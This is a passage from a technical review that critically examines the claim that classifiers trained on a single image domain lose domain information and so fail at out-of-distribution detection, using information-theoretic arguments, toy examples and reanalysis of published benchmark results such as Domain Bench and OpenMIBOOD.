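Westphal and colleagues tested networks with five activation functions, including ReLU. All five showed compression by the new measure, but only tanh did by the standard one. The new measure also fell in deep image classifiers where the standard one barely changed. They still estimated both measures by binning, although they report repeating the experiments with another estimator.

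This doesn't support the minimality premise, because the new quantity describes the output, not the hidden representation. The paper's theorem relating the two measures assumes perfect training accuracy, which makes Q the label, so the formula depends only on the data. For the three-bit toy image, it gives half a bit whether the hidden layers keep or drop the background.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026) measures how well a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output, instead of estimating mutual information. The study covers nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and four trained on smaller photographs. For each convolutional layer, the researchers collected the small patches that its filters take as input and fitted a linear formula to reconstruct each patch from the layer's output. The score, R², is the share of the patches' variation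 that the formula recovers, so 1 means perfect reconstruction.

In seven of the nine ImageNet networks, reconstruction was almost perfect at the first layer but scored only 0.1 to 0.4 at the last, counting only layers whose filters span more than one pixel. To separate the effect of training from that of the layers' design, the researchers repeated the test on the same patches with random weights in each layer. Averaged over layers, the trained weights scored between 0.103 lower and 0.039 higher than the random ones, and they scored lower in 10 of the 13 networks, though often by very little. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the difference was 0.003, well within the roughly 0.01 that can come from the choice of reconstruction formula. Most of the loss therefore came from the design of the layers, such as how many numbers each one outputs, and training added little.

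Training also had opposing effects on reconstruction. Copying only the trained layers' sparsity (how often each neuron outputs zero) onto random weights made reconstruction worse in all 13 networks, while copying the directions in which the trained weights are sensitive improved it in 11.

The study is a limited test of minimality because it measures each layer's loss relative to that layer's own input, not to the original image. A better formula might also recover more, so a low score doesn't prove that the information is gone. Still, if ordinary training discarded everything but the label, we would expect trained layers to do much worse than random ones, and they don't.

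### The best case for minimality

The premise is more plausible than the loss function alone suggests, because people usually add weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Chelombiev and colleagues applied a penalty of this kind to ReLU networks that otherwise showed no compression on average. Even the smallest penalty produced visible compression late in training, and larger ones produced more. Nothnagel and Geiger also found that weight decay can strengthen compression. The effect was clear on the 12-bit strings and small colour photographs, but less clear on digits and clothing.

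Augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image (for example, cropped or flipped) with the label unchanged, could also help. If a laboratory randomly recolours its slides during training, this rewards the classifier for ignoring stain. But the classifier can ignore stain in its final layer while Z still contains it, and the training rewards ignoring only what the laboratory chose to vary. Augmentation does not necessarily make even the outputs independent of the alterations. Westphal and colleagues measured how far the predictions of image classifiers depended on the particular crop or flip, and found that classifiers with *more* of this dependence had smaller gaps between training and test performance.

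The strongest evidence that ordinary training discards everything but the label is *neural collapse*, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020. It occurs in the last-layer features, the numbers that go into the final classification step. As *MahaVar (2026)* describes it, the features of all training images in a class converge toward the class average, so the variation within the class approaches zero. The class averages settle into a regular arrangement, and the classifier ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest. Complete collapse requires training long after the classifier has stopped making errors on the training set, though the trend starts earlier.

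If the collapse were complete, Z would have one value per class on the training set, which is the minimal representation in the theorem. But the spread within each class only approaches zero, and in exact arithmetic Z can still have a different value for every image in a cluster a billionth of a unit wide.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025) deal with this problem in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* by adding a little noise to the features. They rescale the features so that the longest has length 1, and call the standard deviation of the noise σ. If V is the average squared distance between an image's features and its class average, then

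I(X;Z|Y) ≤ V / (2σ²),

in natural units, or nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. The left-hand side is the superfluous information, the term that has to vanish in the collapse proof. If X_d is independent of the label, the same bound also applies to I(X_d;Z). This is the most direct route from ordinary training to domain feature collapse: as the clusters tighten, the bound on domain information goes to zero.

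The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on σ. If V is 0.001 and σ is 0.1, Z has at most 0.07 bits of superfluous information, which is close to minimal. If σ is 0.01, the limit for the same network is 7.2 bits, more than enough to describe the stain. The noise is a mathematical device, and Sakamoto and Sato require only that it be too small to affect the network's output noticeably, so σ can take a wide range of values.

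They also analyse when the clusters tighten. Under gradient descent with weight decay, the variation within classes keeps shrinking after the network has fitted its training labels. Depending on the strength of the weight decay, this shrinking can take far longer than the fitting. That would explain why compression, where researchers see it, often comes late. Someone who stops training once accuracy levels off may therefore never reach it.

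In practice, the degree of collapse varies widely. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization (2026)* measures the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them. The ratio is around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet, where images of the same class differ more than the class averages do. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining (2025)* found no strong evidence of collapse during ordinary training on any of four datasets, two of images and two of text. The variation dropped in the first few epochs, then stayed roughly level, even when training ran for more than three times the usual number of steps.

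Minimality is a reasonable approximation for some easy tasks and a poor one for many others. Colon slides, which vary little within classes, seem closer to the easy tasks, while photographs of rocks seem closer to ImageNet. Both datasets have a single domain, so knowing that a dataset has one domain isn't enough to tell whether the approximation is reasonable.

Neural collapse also describes training images only. Sakamoto and Sato extend it to new images from the training distribution P, with a margin of error that depends on the network's weights and the number of examples. Neither result covers inputs from another distribution. A colon tissue classifier has no class average for handwritten digits, and the tightness of its tissue clusters doesn't determine whether a digit's features land inside one of them or far away. *MahaVar* even treats neural collapse as an aid to OOD detection, and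 proposes a detector based on how an input's distances to the different classes vary.

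## Does zero information about the domain make a classifier blind to new domains?

Even if training did produce a minimal representation, with I(X_d;Z) = 0 as the collapse theorem concludes, a detector that uses Z could still work. The mutual information is zero over training inputs only, whereas a detector has to separate training inputs from inputs from new domains.

### One symbol, two distributions

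Let D be the name of an image's domain, such as "slide" or "digit". If the training set contains only slides, D is always "slide", so I(D;Z) = 0 even if Z is an exact copy of the image, which would be enough to tell a digit from a slide. We therefore can't infer from a value of zero in training whether Z can be used to detect a new domain.

The theorem is about the domain features X_d, such as the darkness of the stain, but I(X_d;Z) is still an average over slides. It measures how well Z separates dark slides from light ones, and its calculation doesn't include any images of digits.

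For detection, the relevant distribution is a mixture. Toss a fair coin, draw an image from the training distribution P if it lands heads and from the foreign distribution Q if it lands tails, and let D record which. D now has 1 bit of entropy, and

I(D;Z) = H(Z) − ½H_P(Z) − ½H_Q(Z),

where H(Z) is the entropy of Z under the mixture, and H_P(Z) and H_Q(Z) are its entropies under P and Q. This quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of Z. It is zero when slides and foreign images produce the same values of Z equally often, and 1 bit when they have no value in common. We can call it the *mixture information*, as opposed to the *training information* in the theorem.

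Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, state the principle behind the argument, which is that a detector cannot use a representation to reduce its uncertainty if the representation shares no information with the detection task. This holds for mixture information, but the later theorem by Yang, Kar and colleagues is about training information. They use the symbol I(X_d;Z) for both, though nothing in their proof connects the two. The symbol first refers to a quantity computed on training data, and later to one they infer from how well detectors separate normal images from foreign ones.

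### Encoders that look identical in training

A toy example shows how much they can differ. Every slide is purple, with glands that are crowded (tumour) or sparse (healthy) and a stain that is light or dark. All four combinations are equally common. The foreign images are green, but their patterns are also crowded or sparse and light or dark, in the same proportions.

An encoder is the part of a network that computes Z from X. On slides, a colour-blind encoder and a colour-sensitive one both output "crowded" or "sparse". On green images, the colour-blind encoder still outputs one of these two values, but the colour-sensitive one outputs a third value that it never uses for slides.

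The two classifiers agree on every training input. For both, I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) are 1 bit and I(X_d;Z) is zero, so both are minimal and sufficient. Any loss computed from their outputs on slides is the same, whatever the value of β, and adding more slides would not distinguish them.

Under the mixture, the colour-blind encoder outputs "crowded" half the time for slides and foreign images alike. The mixture information is therefore zero, and a detector that uses Z can only guess, with an error rate of 50%. The colour-sensitive encoder outputs its third value half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, so Z has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The entropy of Z is 1 bit for slides alone and zero for foreign images alone, which averages to half a bit. The mixture information is therefore 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit, and a detector that uses Z can make no mistakes.

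An encoder can also avoid domain feature collapse and still fail to detect a new domain. Suppose it outputs the pattern and shade of every image but ignores the colour. It keeps everything about X_d that varies among slides, so it is as far from collapse as this example allows. But green images produce the same four outputs in the same proportions as slides do, so detecting them from the outputs is impossible.

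| Encoder | Training information about X_d | Mixture information about D | Lowest possible detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern only, colour-blind | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| Pattern only, colour-sensitive | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0% |
| Pattern and shade, colour-blind | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
| Pattern and shade, colour-sensitive | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0% |

All four combinations are possible, so domain feature collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for blindness to new domains.

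### What decides where foreign inputs land

The inputs that can occur in training form the *support* of P. A training loss depends only on the encoder's outputs for these inputs. Its outputs for other inputs depend on the network's architecture, initial weights and optimization method.

For example, suppose we train a fully connected network, in which each first-layer neuron has its own weight for every pixel, on handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black, with value zero. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, so the corner weights get no gradient and keep their random initial values. A photograph with bright corners then shifts the first layer's outputs by a random amount, which could make the photograph easy to detect. With weight decay, the corner weights shrink towards zero, and the photograph's corners stop having any effect. In a convolutional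 network, the same filters scan the whole image, so the response to a bright corner depends on weights that training adjusted to recognise pen strokes. All three networks could label every digit correctly, even though they respond differently to the photograph.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* gives a simple model in which blindness does follow from training. The input is X = Y·a + s, where the label Y is +1 or −1, a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is noise independent of the label. The representation is Z = AX for some matrix A, and weight decay penalizes large entries in A. Directions at right angles to a help predict the label only if their noise can cancel some of the noise along a. If it can't, the A that predicts the label with the smallest penalty ignores those directions. A foreign input that differs from a slide only by a shift δ in the ignored directions then gets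 the same Z as the slide, because Aδ = 0.

This is a better argument for blindness than the information-theoretic one because it covers inputs outside the training support. But it requires a linear encoder. If a linear encoder is insensitive to a direction, that holds for all inputs, whereas a nonlinear encoder can be insensitive to colour differences among purple slides and still produce a different output when a slide is green.

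Nonlinear networks can also be blind to new domains, because they can map unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. Researchers had described this problem, which they call *feature collapse*, before the theorem. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with two clusters of points in a plane, one for each class. They trained a network to tell the clusters apart, then gave it a grid of unrelated points. The network mapped the plane onto a line and placed a marked point from an unrelated part of the plane on top of one of the classes. A second network, with limits on how much it could distort distances, kept that point separate.

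They also tested two methods that attach a Gaussian process, a predictor that can become less certain as its inputs move away from the training data, to a network's features. This only helps if the network keeps the features of unfamiliar inputs far from those of the training data. After training on CIFAR-10, one method had an AUROC of 49.8% for detecting photographs of house numbers, no better than chance. With a distance-preserving network, it reached 95.9%. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 93.6% and 95.7%, so the difference in detection was hard to predict from accuracy. The other method improved less, from 87.6% to 95.8%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preserving distances, because the two networks also had different architectures.

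This result fits the collapse theory poorly, because Yang, Kar and colleagues class CIFAR-10 as a multi-domain dataset and expect the failure mainly in single-domain ones. Van Amersfoort and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to the loss function of these methods, which includes a penalty that falls as the features of the training points line up. But that penalty involves only training points, so where the network maps an image of a house number still depends on how it extends the collapse to inputs it wasn't trained on.

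### Networks that preserve distances

The usual remedy for feature collapse is to require that the encoder h satisfy

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs x and x′, where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. This is the *bi-Lipschitz* condition. As *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains, the lower bound prevents distinct inputs from collapsing together. It applies to foreign inputs as well as familiar ones, so it provides what the information-theoretic argument lacks, a constraint outside the training support.

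Designers often use residual blocks to limit how much a network shrinks distances between inputs. Each block computes f(x) = x + g(x), where g(x) is a correction to the input. Spectral normalization rescales the weights so that g multiplies distances by at most c, with c below 1. By the triangle inequality, the block then keeps at least a fraction 1 − c of any distance. This guarantee weakens quickly as blocks are stacked. With c = 0.9, one block keeps at least a tenth of the distance, but the guarantee for ten blocks is only one ten-billionth.

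Image networks also have downsampling layers, which reduce resolution. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) shows that these layers bring back feature collapse for fine detail. Under fairly mild conditions, residual blocks still preserve the distance between blurred versions of two images. That could be enough to separate a digit from a slide, but not to recognise images from a new scanner that differ only in fine-grained noise.

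*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) proposes the same constraint for detectors that treat an input as unfamiliar when few training examples have similar features. These detectors often do well, but the constraint may not be the reason. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), Postels, Segu and colleagues varied the constraint's strength and found no strong correlation with detection performance. They suspect that pixel-by-pixel distances between images mean little. For example, moving a striped pattern sideways by one stripe can change every pixel, while adding a small digit in the corner changes only a few.

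Tighter training clusters don't consistently help or hurt detection either. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training penalty that forces each class into a compact cluster, made detection worse. But according to the paper, rescaling all feature vectors to the same length also encourages tight clusters, by bringing on neural collapse early, and it improves detection.

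### How many errors a shortage of information forces

Low mixture information does limit every detector. For two equally likely domains, Fano's inequality is

H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I(D;Z),

where e is the detector's average error rate on normal and foreign images, and H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e.

Someone who has seen Z still has 1 − I(D;Z) bits of uncertainty about the domain. They can work out the detector's verdict from Z, so they would know the domain if they learned whether that verdict was wrong. Learning this gives them at most H_b(e) bits of information, so 1 − I(D;Z) cannot be larger than H_b(e).

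If the mixture information is 0.1 bits, H_b(e) must be at least 0.9, so the error rate is at least 32%. With 0.5 bits the minimum is 11%, and with zero bits it is 50%. Yang, Kar and colleagues use Fano's inequality to extend their theorem to partial collapse, arguing that detection remains unreliable if Z retains only a little domain information. Their argument is correct for mixture information, but their theorem doesn't show that mixture information is low.

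The inequality also lets us calculate the minimum information in Z from the detector's error rates. With softmax confidence, the colon classifier had an average FPR@95 of 53%, so the detector accepted 53% of foreign images and rejected 5% of slides. Its average error was therefore (53% + 5%)/2 = 29%. Since H_b(0.29) is about 0.87, Z must contain at least 0.13 bits of mixture information. Using the two error rates separately raises the minimum to 0.18 bits.

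If the mixture information were exactly zero, FPR@95 would be 95%. The main example of domain feature collapse therefore cannot involve a complete loss of the domain information that matters for detection.

These figures are only minimums. Yang, Kar and colleagues correctly say that poor detection implies "a low lower bound" on the information, but the information itself may be much higher. In their results for colon slides, softmax confidence let through 96.1% of texture photographs, about the same as chance. A detector based on distance to the class averages, applied to the same networks, let through only 13.2%. That is an average error of 9.1%, which requires at least 0.56 bits of information. Softmax confidence alone could have suggested that the networks were blind to textures.

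The choice of detector also affects Yang, Kar and colleagues' comparison of the colon classifier with a network pretrained on varied images. A detector using the pretrained network's features accepted 0.0% of foreign images, which implies at least 0.83 bits of information about the domain, compared with at least 0.13 bits for the colon classifier with softmax confidence. Yang, Kar and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how much information the two representations contain. But the distance detector accepted only 12.5% of foreign images, which raises the colon classifier's minimum to 0.57 bits, so more than half of the apparent gap came from the choice of detector. They acknowledge that I(X_d;Z) could be large even where detection is poor, because a detector may use the information inefficiently.

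The best possible detector also has an error rate of at most ½(1 − I(D;Z)). If the less likely domain has probability p for some value of Z, the best guess is wrong with probability p, which is never more than half of H_b(p). Averaging over all values of Z gives the bound. With 0.56 bits, some detector therefore has an error rate of 22% or less. But finding it may require knowing how foreign images are distributed, and extracting the domain information from Z may take a lot of computation.

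### Information that a detector cannot use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, take the observer's limits into account. They start by choosing a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones. Let H_V(D) be the lowest average log loss that a predictor in V can achieve without seeing Z, and H_V(D|Z) the lowest it can achieve with Z. The *usable information* is the difference:

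I_V(Z → D) = H_V(D) − H_V(D|Z).

If V includes every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be much lower. For example, an encrypted message has almost no usable information for readers without the key. Decrypting the message creates usable information, so the data-processing inequality doesn't hold for this measure.

The same can happen in a detector. Suppose Z is two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, which always match for slides and always differ for foreign images. The mixture information is 1 bit, so perfect detection is possible. But the linear predictor with the lowest log loss gives both domains a probability of one half for every image, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the network also output a third bit recording whether the first two matched, the usable information would rise to 1 bit, although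 the mixture information would stay the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but little that is usable.

Distance measures can also miss information when the differences that carry it are small. Suppose that slides typically differ from one another by about 1 in the directions that separate the classes. In one other direction, all slides measure 0.001 and all foreign images measure 0.01. A threshold of 0.005 in that direction would separate them, but the gap of 0.009 barely changes the ordinary distance. Mahalanobis distance, a common alternative, divides squared differences by the variance in each direction, which should magnify the gap. But programmers often add a small constant to the variance to keep the calculation stable. If that constant is 0.01,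 the gap adds only about 0.008 to the squared distance.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* proves more generally that distance detectors give foreign and training images similar scores if the two groups resemble each other in the directions where Z varies most and neither varies much elsewhere. The theorem assumes this resemblance, so it doesn't explain why foreign images would resemble training images. The paper also explicitly does not claim that "no scoring rule could recover the signal".

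A detector can use the wrong rule even when its encoder loses no information. Postels and colleagues point out that invertible networks, whose features allow exact reconstruction of the input, remain vulnerable to foreign data when their density estimates serve as the detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that helps explain why. Normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector with a perfect model of the normal data flags inputs far from 0 in either direction, so it treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious. Its AUROC is 85.5%. Flagging only large values raises this to 92.1%, but choosing that rule requires knowing that foreign inputs tend to be larger.

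Li and colleagues measured the value of such knowledge in four networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on features from both normal and foreign images, and it did better than standard detectors, which learn only from normal images. In a separate test, they kept only the feature directions most useful for detecting a particular foreign dataset. This raised the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions were specific to that dataset. In one network, the 32 directions that helped detect one set of foreign images worsened detection of two others.

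The oracle still made mistakes on difficult datasets, and Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible for any detector that uses the features. That claim is too strong because their oracle was linear. Its errors show the limits of linear detectors, but a nonlinear detector might have done better with the same features.

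## How badly do classifiers trained on one domain fail in experiments?

Yang, Kar and colleagues tested their theory on Domain Bench, which has 11 single-domain image datasets: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite views, clothing, food, rubbish, plant leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. For each dataset, they withheld a random third of the classes as in-domain OOD and trained on the rest, repeating this for five random splits. The out-of-domain images came from eight other datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, chest X-rays and three collections of small everyday photographs.

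The experiments used three training setups. The first was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the single-domain datasets with ordinary log loss. The second was DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels on a huge range of photographs and then fine-tuned (trained further) on the same datasets. The third was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with a contrastive loss, which pulls images with the same label together in Z and pushes images with different labels apart.

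The table gives the average FPR@95 in percent for the first two, with in-domain OOD before the slash and out-of-domain OOD after it. Random guessing would score 95%.

| Detector | What it measures | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Largest class probability | 61.8 / 38.9 | 65.4 / 43.0 |
| Energy | Overall size of the raw class scores, before softmax | 65.3 / 41.4 | 65.0 / 37.3 |
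| ReAct | Class scores after capping unusually large features | 71.9 / 47.7 | 64.2 / 36.4 |
| NCI | How well the features line up with the predicted class, and how long the feature vector is | 74.5 / 36.1 | 66.7 / 35.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance in Z to nearby training images | 64.4 / 25.8 | 61.9 / 25.4 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance in Z to the closest class average, scaled by the normal variation | 59.9 / 16.2 | 62.5 / 18.5 |

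These results are poor. People can easily tell a house number from a playing card, yet even the best detector accepted about one foreign image in six. The failure is partial, though, since every detector did far better than chance.

The detectors usually did even worse on withheld classes than on foreign domains. A withheld tissue type has the same domain features as the other slides, so losing those features can't explain the failure on withheld classes. In some cases, the detectors did worse on foreign domains. On satellite images, for example, softmax confidence accepted 49.8% of the foreign images and 41.3% of the withheld classes. Yang, Kar and colleagues cite results like this as confirmation of their theory.

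Error rates varied widely between datasets. With softmax confidence, the butterfly classifier accepted 15.4% of foreign images and the kidney-tissue classifier accepted 76.6%. The Mahalanobis detector accepted only 3.8% when applied to the same kidney networks. The averages exclude the rock photographs, which Yang, Kar and colleagues treat as an outlier. Including them would raise the ResNet-50's out-of-domain averages to about 42% for softmax confidence, 29% for nearest neighbours and 19% for Mahalanobis.

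The study's design makes it hard to attribute the failures to training on a single domain. The ResNet-50 and DINOv2 had already been trained on a wide range of images. The contrastive network was trained on one domain only, and it did worse than the ResNet-50 with both distance detectors (32.9% for nearest neighbours and 34.7% for Mahalanobis), but it also had a different loss. The study also has no multi-domain control. Isolating the effect would require training the same network on equal numbers of classes and images, drawn from one domain in one case and from several in the other.

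The researchers chose the detectors' settings partly with validation images from Tiny ImageNet, one of the eight foreign datasets. A hospital with no foreign images to tune on may therefore get slightly worse results.

### What the 53% figure measures

The 53% in the study's abstract is the colon classifier's average over eight foreign datasets, not its result for digits alone. Softmax confidence did much better on some of those datasets than on others:

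| Foreign images | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 3.3% |
| Scenes | 36.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.8% |
| House numbers | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 66.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 72.4% |
| Textures | 96.1% |

The classifier nearly always rejects chest X-rays but does no better than chance on textures. If it had lost all domain information, it would do about equally badly on every row. Perhaps close-up textures look more like stained tissue than chest X-rays do, but the study doesn't test this.

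Yang, Kar and colleagues use the chest X-rays to argue that the failure extends to nearby domains, which a hospital is more likely to mix up. They quote the result for ReAct, the worst of the six detectors, which accepted 41.0% of the X-rays. The other five accepted between 3.1% and 16.7%.

The choice of network matters just as much. The fine-tuned DINOv2, trained on the same colon slides, accepted 11.4% of foreign images with softmax confidence and 0.3% with Mahalanobis. The choice of metric matters too. With softmax confidence, the ResNet-50 had a high AUROC of 90.9% on foreign images, even though it accepted more than half of them.

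### The geometric account

In March 2026, the same five researchers offered a different explanation in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, based on the shape of the representation instead of its mutual information. The ResNet-50 represents each image as 2,048 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. They argue that training on a single domain flattens the cloud of points, so that it varies almost entirely in a few directions. If foreign images differ from normal ones mainly in the other directions, distance detectors will barely detect the difference.

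*Effective rank* measures how flat the cloud is. Let p_i be the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th principal direction. Then

r = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

If the variance is spread evenly over k directions, r equals k. If one direction has 99% of the variance and another has 1%, r is 1.06, although the cloud has two dimensions.

The averages of C classes span at most C − 1 directions, just as three points always lie in a plane. If the images of each class cluster tightly around their average, nearly all the variance lies in those directions, which the paper calls the *class subspace*. In practice, the paper uses the directions with the most variance as the class subspace, whether or not they separate the classes.

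In six of the eight datasets the researchers measured, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. For example, it was 5.2 for six types of colon tissue and 65.3 for 67 kinds of food. The exceptions were the datasets of rubbish, with an effective rank of 79.0 for six classes, and rocks, with 307.9 for five.

A low effective rank doesn't guarantee that images of the same class have similar features. The yoga network's features had an effective rank of 4.5 for four poses, but 65% of their variance was between images of the same pose, so the low rank was mostly not due to differences between poses.

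The paper's main theorem covers detectors based on nearest-neighbour distance. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two representations is the sum of a part inside the class subspace and a part outside it. The theorem relies on three conditions:

- For normal images, the squared length of the outside part is at most τ² on average.
- The same holds for foreign images. The theorem's statement omits this condition, but the proof uses it.
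- Inside the subspace, normal and foreign images differ by at most a small amount ε.

The detector's scores for the two groups therefore differ by at most ε + 4τ² in Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one would have to move one group's scores to turn them into the other's. The paper makes a similar argument for softmax confidence and energy, but also assumes that the final layer barely responds to anything outside the subspace.

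The stated bound is wrong because it mixes up distances and squared distances. Suppose all normal images, including the training images, lie exactly on their class averages, and foreign images lie at the same points except for a shift of 0.1 in one outside direction. Then ε is 0 and τ is 0.1, so the theorem allows a difference in scores of at most 0.04. But every normal image scores 0 and every foreign image scores 0.1. An intermediate step of the proof has a bound proportional to τ, which is the right order, instead of τ².

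A bigger problem is that the theorem doesn't cover how much normal scores vary. A small difference between the two groups' scores prevents detection only if normal scores vary by more than that difference. In the example, a threshold of 0.05 would separate the groups perfectly, even though their scores are close. Tight clusters can reduce the variation in normal scores along with the difference, so they don't necessarily make detection harder.

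The paper's own measurements suggest that a usable difference often remains. The part of Z outside the class subspace was larger on average for foreign images in 38 of 40 splits, though the two groups may still overlap a lot. Both exceptions were among the six flattened datasets. A detector called ViM, which combines the length of the outside part with the class scores, accepted 26.4% of foreign images on average over the eight datasets, compared with 51.3% for softmax confidence and 25.6% for Mahalanobis.

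### Does a flattened representation predict failure?

If flattening causes the failure, networks with the flattest representations should be the worst at detecting foreign images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports the figures needed to check this for its ResNet-50 networks but doesn't put them side by side. The last two columns are FPR@95 on foreign images.

| Dataset | Effective rank ÷ classes | Variance within classes | Accuracy | Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence |
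|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 0.86 | 0.9% | 99.7% | 12.7% | 53.0% |
| Clothing | 0.88 | 2.8% | 98.4% | 6.3% | 19.7% |
| Food | 0.97 | 2.0% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| Kidney tissue | 1.06 | 7.2% | 78.9% | 3.7% | 76.6% |
| Yoga | 1.13 | 65.1% | 84.8% | 30.2% | 34.8% |
| Satellite | 1.15 | 6.5% | 99.3% | 13.7% | 49.8% |
| Rubbish | 13.17 | 77.2% | 90.0% | 14.5% | 34.7% |
| Rocks | 61.58 | 89.5% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 71.3% |

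The results don't fit the prediction. The rock network has by far the least flattened representation, yet it has the second-worst result with either detector. The clothing and kidney networks are among the flattest, and they have the two best Mahalanobis results. The theory predicts a negative rank correlation between the first column and each detector's error, but across the eight datasets it is +0.43 for Mahalanobis and +0.10 for softmax confidence. These figures give no sign that flattening hurts, but with only eight datasets neither correlation is distinguishable from chance, so they don't show that it helps either.

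Accuracy predicts the error rate somewhat better. The three least accurate classifiers (food, rocks and kidney tissue) have the three highest error rates with softmax confidence. This is to be expected, because a classifier that is unsure about many normal images needs a low threshold to accept 95% of them, and foreign images then pass easily. The rank correlation between accuracy and error is −0.52 for softmax confidence and −0.57 for Mahalanobis, which is still weak evidence with eight datasets. Low accuracy also doesn't always ruin a distance detector, as the kidney tissue result shows.

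The food network is unusual because it looks thoroughly collapsed but mislabels nearly half of new images. Only 2% of the variance in its training images is within classes. Many new food photographs probably land away from the tight training clusters. If so, a distance detector has to accept large distances to let 95% of normal food images through, and it then accepts images from other domains too.

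The rock dataset also has only 1,245 training images, too few to estimate how 2,048 features vary together, as the Mahalanobis detector requires. The images are inconsistent, too. Some are close-ups of a rock's surface, others show whole rock formations outdoors, and Yang, Kar and colleagues found what looks like a marble countertop among the marble. A few odd images can greatly affect the results. When they added a filter based on a separate pretrained network, rejecting 2% of the training images instead of 1% reduced the share of foreign images accepted from 52.5% to 27.9%. They suggest that the rocks may not really form a narrow domain. That is reasonable, but according to the theory a wider domain should be safer, and the rock dataset was not.

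The second paper isn't an independent replication of the first, either. Its softmax results match the first paper's to within rounding on five of the eight datasets, so the two papers seem to share trained networks.

There is some evidence on the other side. As DINOv2 was fine-tuned on a single domain, its effective rank fell and its FPR@95 generally rose. Many other things change during fine-tuning, so this doesn't show that the lower rank raised the FPR@95. Attempts to raise the rank gave mixed results. When a second network guided the training, the effective rank for colon tissue rose from 5.2 to 12.1 and the Mahalanobis error fell from 12.7% to 0.7%. For yoga, the rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0, but the error hardly changed (30.2% before, 31.7% after).

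Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a network on 100 ImageNet classes and measured how tightly each class clustered in each layer and how well that layer could be used to detect out-of-distribution images. Layers with tighter clusters were better for detection, with a correlation of 0.77. Their explanation is that compact classes overlap less with out-of-distribution images.

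The tighter layers were worse at a different task, with a correlation of −0.60. Harun and colleagues call this task OOD generalization, but they mean training a new classifier on a layer's features to recognise another dataset's classes, which differs from labelling familiar classes correctly after a shift. Their detection result doesn't directly test the collapse theory, because ImageNet covers many domains and a network's layers differ in much more than how tightly their classes cluster. Still, the detection result is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that neural collapse is "catastrophic for OOD detection".

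### Results from other laboratories

*OpenMIBOOD* provides the most useful independent test of narrow classifiers. It applied 24 detectors to three medical classifiers, one for dividing cells in tumour slides, one for surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and one for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The foreign images came from clearly different medical settings, such as eye surgery for the instrument classifier and heart scans for the brain classifier. The table shows the AUROC for three of the detectors.

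| Classifier | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis, last features only | Mahalanobis, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | 80.9% | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| Surgical instruments | 32.5% | 51.5% | 98.5% |
| Brain scans | 78.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The instrument classifier failed more completely than anything in Domain Bench. Its softmax result was well below chance, so it was usually more confident about foreign images than about normal ones. The same happened with foreign images that were closer to the normal ones. When the classifier labelled something a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on normal images and 94% on images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. The features of those robotic instruments were mostly near the grasper class.

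A total loss of domain information would give an AUROC of 50%. Reversing the score would turn the observed 32.5% into 67.5%, so softmax confidence does carry some information about the domain, but the detector uses it in the wrong direction. Someone with only normal images couldn't know to reverse the score.

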